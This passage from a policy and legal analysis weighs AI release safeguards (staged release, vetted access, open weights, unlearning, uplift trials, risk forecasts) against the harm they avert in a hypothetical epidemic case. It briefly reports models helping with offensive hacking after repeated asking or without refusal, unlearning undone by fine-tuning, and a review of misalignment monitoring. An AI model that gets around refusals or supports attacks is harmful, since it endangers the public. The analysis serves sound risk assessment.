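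| Unlearning by RMU | Cut the WMDP biology score from about 64% to 31% | One extra round of training; virology fell to the level of guessing | Everyone who needs the removed subject | Researchers undid leading methods within 16 steps |
| Filtering of training data | Kept knowledge of biological threats low | Under 1% of training computing, but only if done before training | The developer for screening; probably scientists in neighboring fields | It resisted up to 10,000 steps, but the model can use material that someone supplies |

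## What staged release and withheld weights prevent and cost

A filter protects the public only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Decisions about who may use a model, and in what form, therefore affect most other safeguards and can be safeguards themselves. The family in the epidemic case could argue that the developer should have offered the model to vetted laboratories before releasing it to the public, or should have withheld the weights.

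### From internal use to downloadable weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one published with its training data and code. Four steps along this range matter most for choosing an alternative safeguard.

| Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | What it gives up at this step |
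|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Everything, including ending the project unannounced | Little, though outsiders can't test the model |
| Vetted outsiders | Monitor each user and revoke access | Certainty about who is using it, since people share logins |
| Anyone, through a website or programming interface | Monitor use, limit it, update filters, ban accounts, withdraw the model | The choice of users |
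| Anyone who downloads the weights | Publish a newer version | Monitoring, bans, updates and withdrawal |

A developer can reverse any of the first three steps by closing an account, limiting access to vetted users again or switching the model off, although it can't take back answers the model has already given. Publishing the weights is irreversible because every downloaded copy keeps working. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that whoever holds a copy can also connect it to other tools and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

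As a middle option between withholding and publishing the weights, a developer can let only approved people download them. This creates some barrier, but Solaiman considers it unreliable because researchers share things with one another. Even a hosted model's weights can leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later.

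### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI ran the best-known early trial of staged release with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company built four sizes, from 124 million weights to about 1.5 billion. It published the smallest in February and held back the others until May, August and November because it worried that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse.

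*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did with the nine months. Four universities and institutes studied the model, some under a legal agreement that gave them early copies. One group examined how extremists might use it, and another tested how easily its text fooled readers. OpenAI also monitored online forums where disinformation campaigns organize. It saw people discuss misuse, but they seemed to lack the skill to carry it out, and it found no direct misuse in public forums. It acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

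The absence of visible misuse of GPT-2 is hard to interpret. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model may have prevented some, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to need a delay. The delay could not have lasted much longer. A group from Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest one, partly to show that outsiders could. A student in Munich who had also reproduced GPT-2 decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. By the end, OpenAI accepted that motivated people could replicate its results whatever it did.

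### Vetted access in 2026

By 2026 the leading developers were applying staged release to much more capable models, mainly because those models could be used to attack software. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The company said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners were to fix as many flaws as they could before others had a similar model.

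Anthropic wrote on May 22 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. Eighteen days later, on June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public with wide filters. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The public therefore waited nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview and then got a restricted version.

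A plaintiff can point to the Fable and Mythos pairing as a better alternative than keeping a model from everyone, because the developer can stage only the dangerous abilities and release the rest. But the pairing has drawbacks. To investigate attempts to break Fable's filters, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this hurts the company's relations with customers. A hospital or law firm might refuse to use the model on those terms.

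OpenAI chose its vetted users differently, aiming for objective criteria and automated checks because it thought no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), from February, explains that safeguards had been obstructing legitimate work because a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer or a thief. People who verified their identity would meet fewer restrictions. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to analyze programs without their source code.

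Glasswing had about 50 partners in May. A list that short is easy to supervise, but it leaves out most people who maintain the world's software. OpenAI's program reaches many more of them but has more chances to admit an impostor. An identity check is also only indirect evidence of what a person intends. For biology, the shorter list seems safer, since one wrongly admitted user could do far more harm and there are fewer laboratories to check.

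### Whether defenders use the head start

The argument for giving defenders a model first depends on defenders fixing flaws before attackers catch up. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) allows a partial test. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75, or about one in seven.

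That count was taken early, and Anthropic thought it missed some fixes. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. But Anthropic also described maintainers as overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Many maintainers are volunteers, and their projects would benefit more from extra people to write fixes than from a longer head start.

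Companies that own their code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. OpenAI credits its Codex Security tool with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws. So defenders benefit from capable models, but the figures for public tools suggest that some of this benefit doesn't require exclusive access.

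Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that a head start works. Suppose defenders need 1/μ years on average to put a protection in place, attackers need 1/λ years on average to get a comparable model elsewhere, and the developer publishes its model after τ years. If both waiting times are random, with a constant chance of ending at any moment, the chance that a defender finishes before either event is

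μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders and attackers each need six months on average, and the developer also waits six months, a defender has a 43 percent chance of finishing in time. Doubling the wait to a year raises the chance only to 49 percent, because attackers often find another model first. Keeping the six-month wait but cutting the defenders' average to two months raises it to 74 percent. If these invented figures are anywhere near right, a developer that stages a release should put at least as much effort into helping defenders act as into extending the delay.

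A head start would probably be worth less in the epidemic case. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but vaccine researchers would not know which pathogen to prepare for, and testing and manufacturing would take much longer than nine weeks. Laboratories could use the time to improve disease surveillance or screen DNA orders better, but a plaintiff who proposes early access for laboratories should explain what they would have finished before the attack.

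### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Staged release makes people wait for a model, and in June 2026 the US government accidentally created a test of what they lose by waiting. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals immediately. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30. Fable returned the next day.

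Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Hua counted each group's pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and how many their projects accepted within a week. Comparing changes over time in the two groups helps separate the effect of losing Fable from other events that month.

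During the suspension, Fable's share of the first group's pull requests fell from 82.3 percent to 0.9 percent, and about three-quarters listed Opus 4.8. Opus scored 10.8 points lower than Fable on a standard coding benchmark. Yet the acceptance rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. The programmers also did not slow down, opening 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable's release.

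This is good evidence that a short interruption did little harm to these programmers' output, but the measure could miss a lot. Projects were already accepting 92.7 percent of the group's changes, which left little room for improvement, and acceptance often involved no outside judgment. In a sample that Hua checked, programmers merged 95 percent of the changes themselves, and 90 percent of the changes had no approval from another account. The measure also treats trivial and difficult changes alike, and three days was too short for anyone to become dependent on Fable. Scientists who use a model for research might have lost more.

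The result also depended on users having a close substitute. When a developer delays a new model but leaves its predecessor available, users lose only the new model's improvements. An order shutting down every Anthropic model would have been a much harsher test.

The company's own losses are less clear. Anthropic's prospectus warned that similar orders could seriously damage its reputation, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The report gives no figure for what the June order cost. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central forecast of the company's value near $1.1 trillion but cut its pessimistic forecast from $750 billion to $627 billion. The pessimistic forecast recovered to about $720 billion once the order ended.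 These are one forecaster's estimates, and a fall in a company's value is a poor measure of what its users lose.

The episode also showed foreign customers that a government can now withdraw a hosted model by administrative order, at any time and without notice, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out. Nobody can withdraw weights that a customer has already downloaded.

### What open weights provide

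When a developer withholds weights, users lose several benefits, including reliability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, notes that a provider can't alter or retire a model its customers run themselves. The customers' data also stays with them, which would suit the hospital that can't accept 30 days of data retention.

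Researchers need weights for some safety work. The fine-tuning tests that exposed the weakness of unlearning could not have been run through an ordinary chat window, and AISI's transparency team relies on open models. Outsiders can also audit a published model without the developer's permission, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it to their needs.

Open weights also increase competition. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model. Solaiman argues that closed release concentrates power in a few rich, mostly Western companies, whose values then shape systems used everywhere.

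A cheap, private model that nobody can switch off is as useful to criminals as it is to hospitals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later Chinese open model, helped British and American government testers with offensive cyber operations without refusing.

### Testing weights before publishing them

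In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended no immediate government restrictions on open weights. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, proposed that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act later. The recommendation applied to the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

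OpenAI produced some of that kind of evidence before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Testing the models only as released would have understated the danger, because anyone can retrain published weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Its biological capabilities were at most slightly greater than those of other open models.

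The original gap was small on at least one biology test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that other open models of the time did about as well.

Worst-case fine-tuning is the right kind of test for an open release, and a developer that skipped it would have trouble defending its decision. But the test can't account for training methods invented later, which attackers can apply to weights they have kept for years. And if each developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last open one, these small increases could add up to a large one that no single release caused.

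### How far open models trail

A rival's open release can end the protection that withholding weights provides, so how long that protection lasts depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI tested two open models in 2026 on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models from February on the short tasks and a closed model from the previous November on the simulated attacks. These results put the leading open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

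The gap may be wider for the hardest attacks. AISI cautioned that its result did not show how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April. In the later government test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. For late 2026, several months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for hacking in general, and a longer lag is plausible for the most advanced work. None of these tests covers biology, where the lag could be quite different.

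### When other developers publish

If an open model with the same abilities will appear within months, a developer can argue that its restraint achieves very little. Commey adds that restriction may even delay defenders longer than the attackers it is meant to stop, because a government or a rich criminal group can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or copy a hosted model's abilities, while a volunteer who maintains a small software project can't. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that restricting one model is necessary but insufficient, because what an attacker can do also depends on the tools and instructions built around a model.

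The first reason to withhold a model is that some people have no other way to get it. Commey's illustrative figures give sophisticated attackers a 61 percent chance of finding a substitute within a year and ordinary defenders a 50 percent chance. If the model is equally useful to everyone, publishing it now adds 39 percent of its capability to what attackers could expect to have after a year, and 50 percent to what defenders could expect. It adds nearly 100 percent for an opportunist who would never have found a substitute. Someone who would start an epidemic could well be such an opportunist, at least until a rival developer publishes a comparable model.

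One developer's restraint may also encourage others to hold back. After OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington took a similar approach with their own model, and the student in Munich withheld his copy. But those were small communities in 2019, and a Chinese company competing for users today would probably be harder to persuade.

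Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, giving defenders the model first and publishing later in 31.3 percent, keeping the model under control in 18.3 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose. Control came out best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3 percent with wide ones. The analysis also takes the loss from a catastrophe as an input, so a jury can't use it to decide how to treat an epidemic.

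On balance, one developer's restraint matters mainly while it is ahead, before an equally capable open model exists. A developer can't excuse an open release merely by showing that its rivals do the same, but it can use their releases as evidence that withholding would have prevented little. The family would answer that the comparison has to use the models available on the day of release. A rival's model that appeared six months later doesn't help the developer's case if the attacker used the developer's weights in the first month.

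A rival's release also reduces the benefits lost by withholding weights, though developers are less likely to mention this. Hospitals and safety researchers can download the rival's model too. Withholding then prevents only the harm attackers could do beyond what the rival's model allows, and other users lose only the benefits that the rival's model doesn't provide.

### Delay, restriction and permanent withholding

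A plaintiff who objects to an open release could argue that the developer should have waited, limited access to vetted users, or never published the weights. Each alternative needs its own risk-utility calculation.

A delay deprives everyone of the benefits of openness for a fixed period. It prevents only the harm that would have occurred during that period and any later harm that defenders use the time to prevent. Restricted access for vetted users can last much longer because the most valuable users keep their access. It excludes people who fail the vetting or never apply, such as a volunteer maintainer or a scientist at an unknown university, and the developer has to check every applicant. Permanent withholding prevents the most harm if no rival catches up, but it gives up private use, outside research and protection from sudden withdrawal for as long as it lasts. The developer can change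 its mind later, which it can't do after publishing the weights.

Delay is the easiest of these alternatives to propose and often the hardest to justify. Suppose nothing will change during a six-month delay. If the monthly risk from open weights exceeds the monthly benefit, waiting only postpones a bad decision, and if the benefit exceeds the risk, waiting loses six months of that benefit. A delay is the best choice only when something will improve in the meantime: maintainers will fix the flaws, the developer will finish a better safeguard, or a rival's release will make the added risk small. The family would need to identify that improvement and show that the developer could have expected it when releasing the weights.

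## Estimating the catastrophic harm a safeguard would avert

A developer can measure the burden of a biology filter by running it for a month, but can't measure how many deaths it prevents that way, because no attacker has yet deliberately caused a large epidemic. A court or regulator still needs an estimate, because the harm averted is one side of the Hand formula and omitting it amounts to setting it to zero.

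### The parts of the estimate

For one kind of attack over one year, the harm a safeguard averts is

N × (p₁ − p₀) × L × s.

N is the number of people who would seriously attempt an attack. Each has a chance p₁ of succeeding with the unguarded model and p₀ with the best other tools, such as textbooks, search engines and rival models. L is the loss from one successful attack, and s is the share of the model's added harm that the safeguard prevents.

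Suppose, with invented figures, that one person every ten years tries to start an epidemic, so N is 0.1. That person has a 2 percent chance of success with other tools and a 6 percent chance with the model. An epidemic would kill a million people, and the filter removes 60 percent of the added harm. On average it averts

0.1 × (0.06 − 0.02) × 1,000,000 × 0.6 = 2,400 deaths a year.

Without the final term, the result is 4,000 deaths a year. This is the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. A plaintiff who forgot to subtract p₀ would credit the filter with averting 3,600 deaths, 50% more than the true figure of 2,400.

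The number of people who try may also depend on the model, since someone who would never have attempted an attack alone might do so with a patient expert assistant. If the model raised N from 0.1 to 0.2 in this example, its marginal risk would rise from 4,000 deaths a year to 10,000, because the newcomers' whole chance of success counts as added risk.

The share s differs from the share of test prompts a filter blocks, for the reasons given with the filters' test results. It also depends on whether the filter runs everywhere it should. A filter that would stop 95 percent of the harm but is missing from a tenth of the traffic stops at most about 86 percent, and less if attackers find the gap.

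The estimate is a product of its terms, so their errors multiply too. If two of the terms could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research nonprofit GovAI, is the most complete published attempt to fill in these terms. Righetti estimates the risk from "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organization. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The estimate excludes governments, larger groups and anthrax attacks, so he suggests treating it as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

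He divides the people who might attack into three groups: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others. For each group he estimates what share could make a known virus in a laboratory, how many would get past DNA suppliers' checks and the police, and how many would try in a given year. He then puts the chance that a released virus would spread widely at about 20 percent and estimates how many people it would kill.

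He estimates that about 20 percent of the biologists and 1 percent of the science graduates could now make such a virus. In his main AI scenario, where a model coaches people through laboratory work and helps them plan, those shares rise to 40 percent and 11 percent. He also assumes that an easier attack would tempt more people, so he doubles the rate at which graduates try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year.

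In this scenario, the number of people able to carry out the work rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to 1.05 percent. Given the 20 percent chance that a release spreads, this implies roughly one release every 19 years instead of one every 130. Estimated deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures assume no new safeguards, so the added 12,000 deaths a year correspond to the first three terms of the formula, before multiplying by s.

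Righetti's results depend heavily on N and p₁ rising together. Estimated deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises, even to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises, even to one person per million. They exceed 100,000 if both rise to those levels. A company's tests can show whether a model makes people more capable, but they reveal very little about whether it makes anyone more willing.

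The loss is better supported by evidence than the other terms because natural pandemics offer a reasonable comparison. Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Most of the estimates he reviewed fell between 1 million and 4.5 million, but much of that average came from a small chance of epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Excluding those epidemics lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Forecasters thought an attacker was much less likely to cause such an epidemic than the natural record suggests, perhaps because a virus that deadly would be hard to design.

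Righetti's estimates of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year are medians, so half of his simulations gave lower numbers and half gave higher ones. The Hand formula requires the mean, which is larger because a few simulations produce very high death tolls. His 90 percent range for the AI scenario runs from 1,200 deaths a year to 305,000. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, the usual skewed shape for such estimates, the mean is about four times the median, and the added deaths come to nearly 50,000 a year instead of 12,000. A developer would naturally prefer the median, so a court should ask which one an expert is reporting.

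Righetti's scenario also concerns AI systems in general, while a lawsuit concerns one company's model. If several equally capable models were available when the attacker asked for help, p₀ would already include most of the increase, and the marginal risk from the defendant's model would be much smaller than 12,000 deaths. The full figure is most accurate for a developer well ahead of the others.

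### Trials with novices

Righetti had to assume how much a model would help in the laboratory. Researchers have since measured this directly as uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have a model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the most realistic trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks for five tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on the design but did not control it.

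The models made no detectable difference. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 153 people took part, and the main result was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of those with both models and the internet, 5.2 percent completed all three, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. Some of the models had their biology safeguards removed, so the result bears on p₁, the chance of success with an unguarded model.

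Those percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other. By a rough calculation, the true effect of the models could be anything from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6. The trial therefore can't rule out that models nearly doubled the success rate. It does count against a rise of 10 points for these novices and these models, which is the rise Righetti's scenario requires. His scenario concerns science graduates with three months to make influenza, so the comparison is only approximate.

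*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found the opposite for work done on computers. It compared novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also worked on four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three. The models often did better alone than with novices, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

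The two results are compatible if the remaining difficulty is physical work. A model can explain why cells are dying, but the novice still has to keep them sterile. For the epidemic case, the laboratory trial deserves more weight because an attacker has to make something, not just answer questions about it. The computer study is still relevant to an attacker who already has laboratory skills but lacks specialized knowledge.

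Both results will also become outdated. The laboratory trial used models from the summer of 2025, so a developer defending a model released in late 2026 could not rely on it for long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since written that the company has "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" and has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the statement, which Amodei made while defending Anthropic's safety record and the money it had given up to protect that record. The blocked attempts are at least some evidence that N is not zero, though typing a dangerous request does not make someone a capable attacker.

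### What forecasters expect

Trials cover only some of the terms, so researchers have also asked experts to judge the whole risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey of this kind for the Forecasting Research Institute. They questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of whom had doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various advances in AI would change that chance.

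In the institute's memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of skill at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

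The researchers also asked how much safeguards could reduce the risk. If AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent. With safeguards, the median estimate fell to 0.4 percent, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. Even if every such epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the minimum in the survey, this reduction of 0.85 percentage points would save an average of 850 lives a year.

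A plaintiff can't credit all of this to a filter. The safeguards in the question included keeping model weights closed, protecting models against jailbreaks, and legally requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A single developer can adopt the first two only for its own models and can't impose the third. The result supports the view that good safeguards are worth a great deal when everyone adopts them, but it doesn't show what s is for one company's filter.

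Parry and colleagues ran a second survey about the laboratory trial, with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before learning the results, the median participant expected 27 percent of the novices with models to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists, whom a court would normally call to testify on laboratory skill, were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent. The superforecasters were closest, with 16 percent. The groups were too small to show much about which kind of expert forecasts better.

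| Estimate | Event | Baseline chance per year | Chance with more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Attack by a lone wolf, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers (median) | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Williams and colleagues' experts (median) | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches the best virologists on the troubleshooting test |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters (median) | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial | 0.7% if a new trial finds that models raise novices' success fivefold |

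The medians are fairly close, which makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Righetti co-wrote the first survey and chose superforecasters who had done well in it to review his own model. He showed all 11 reviewers a draft of his reasoning before they gave their estimates, which probably drew their answers toward his. The estimates also cover different events. Parry and colleagues' definition includes accidental laboratory leaks, which a filter against malicious requests would do little to prevent.

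Individual forecasters disagree far more than the medians suggest. In the second survey's first round, a quarter of the participants put the annual risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1 percent or more. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Righetti's reviewers gave a median 90 percent range of 550 to 250,000 deaths a year for the AI scenario.

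The forecasters have also been wrong in both directions. AI achieved its results on the troubleshooting test years earlier than they predicted, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices with hands-on work. After learning of that overestimate, 26 of the 65 who responded again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it.

A range of 0.2 to 1.5 percent summarizes the medians more fairly than either end. A plaintiff could present 1.5 percent as the experts' current estimate, because AI has met the condition attached to it. But the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed later, after o3 had met the condition, gave a median of 0.3 percent. Although they were mostly different people and may not have known about o3's result, their lower figure suggests that forecasters are less alarmed by AI passing a test of knowledge once it has happened than when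 they imagine it.

### Risks with and without a record

Counting past events, as an actuary normally would, does little to settle a dispute like this when the record contains no attacks. At Righetti's baseline rate of 0.15 percent a year, the chance of fifty years without an epidemic caused by a lone wolf is about 93 percent. At 1 percent a year, it is still about 60 percent. Fifty years without such an epidemic would therefore barely help distinguish a rate that a developer might tolerate from one several times higher, and the AI models in question have existed for only a few years.

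Cyber misuse is easier to count because break-ins and thefts happen constantly, victims report some of them, and insurers record the costs. Suppose investigators identify 400 serious break-ins a year in which the attackers used a particular hosted model. That number would usually vary by no more than about 40 by chance alone. If the developer introduced a filter and the number fell to 300, the change would be visible within a year, and L would be the average cost of a break-in.

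Some terms would still need judgment. Investigators often don't know which model an attacker used, and criminals blocked by a filter can switch to an open model, so when one company's incidents fall, some of them may have moved to another company's model. The best open models were only months behind on hacking tasks in 2026, so p₀ also rises quickly, and an estimate of the harm averted by a cyber filter might stay accurate for half a year.

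Even a long record of ordinary break-ins, such as thefts of customer data, is also a poor guide to the likelihood of the worst cyberattacks, such as one that shuts down a national power grid for a month. A court can count mid-sized losses but will need forecasts for the most extreme ones, as it does for epidemics.

Forecasts also vary greatly with the size of the event. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Spread evenly over the period, these probabilities come to 4 or 5 percent a year, many times the estimates for a large epidemic. A plaintiff who multiplies the probability of a small disaster by the deaths from a huge one would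 seriously overstate the expected harm.

### Putting deaths into dollars

A safeguard's costs are mostly measured in dollars and the harm it averts mostly in lives, so applying the Hand formula requires a common unit. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they base on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

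The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million per statistical life for analyses that use 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department adjusts the value every year for prices and real incomes.

The estimate depends a good deal on the value assigned to each death. Righetti used $8.75 million per death, from a 2022 document by the federal emergency-management agency, and valued his 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion a year. At the department's current figure, the same deaths come to $170 billion. His reviewers' medians imply only 6,000 added deaths, or $85 billion at that current figure.

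Some people reject the method because it puts a price on life. A version of this objection applies particularly well to AI misuse, because the value of a statistical life comes from people's decisions about risks to themselves, such as accepting a dangerous job for higher pay. The victims of an epidemic would have made no such bargain with the developer. People may also demand more money to let a company impose a risk on them than they would pay to avoid it.

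Others accept the method but dispute how much each person should count. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi's reply that there was "no sound rationale" for it. Income is a harder problem because the American figure rises with American incomes, so the same reasoning gives a lower value in a poor country, and an epidemic would kill people in rich and poor countries alike. Using one value for everybody seems better here, since a developer's duty to avoid killing someone should not depend on the victim's income.

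The method also omits much of the harm when the loss is very large. People who price a one-in-10,000 risk to themselves are not considering a disaster that closes hospitals and schools and leaves survivors without their families. Righetti's $100 billion figure excludes illness, economic damage and lost education. Multiplying deaths by $14.2 million therefore gives a figure best treated as a minimum for the harm from a severe epidemic.

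A jury that dislikes pricing lives can instead divide the safeguard's cost by the number of deaths it would avert. The jury then doesn't have to state what a life is worth, but it must still decide whether the result is too much to spend on saving one person.

### The developer's estimate of its own risk

Some developers now publish estimates of the risks from their own models, and outside reviewers have begun to check them. The best-documented check is of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

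Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Their October review covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rather than misuse by people. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was the same, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

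Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after the company commented.

METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but said the company's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Readers can check only part of the reviewers' reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers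 move faster.

In both cases the outsiders accepted the company's answer but found weaknesses in the support for it. Those weaknesses matter especially in the Hand formula, because "low" does not specify a probability. With 2.5 million deaths at stake, an annual risk of 0.1 percent means 2,500 expected deaths a year, and a risk of 0.001 percent means 25. Both risks could reasonably be called low, but a safeguard that is clearly worth its cost at the first could be hard to justify at the second.

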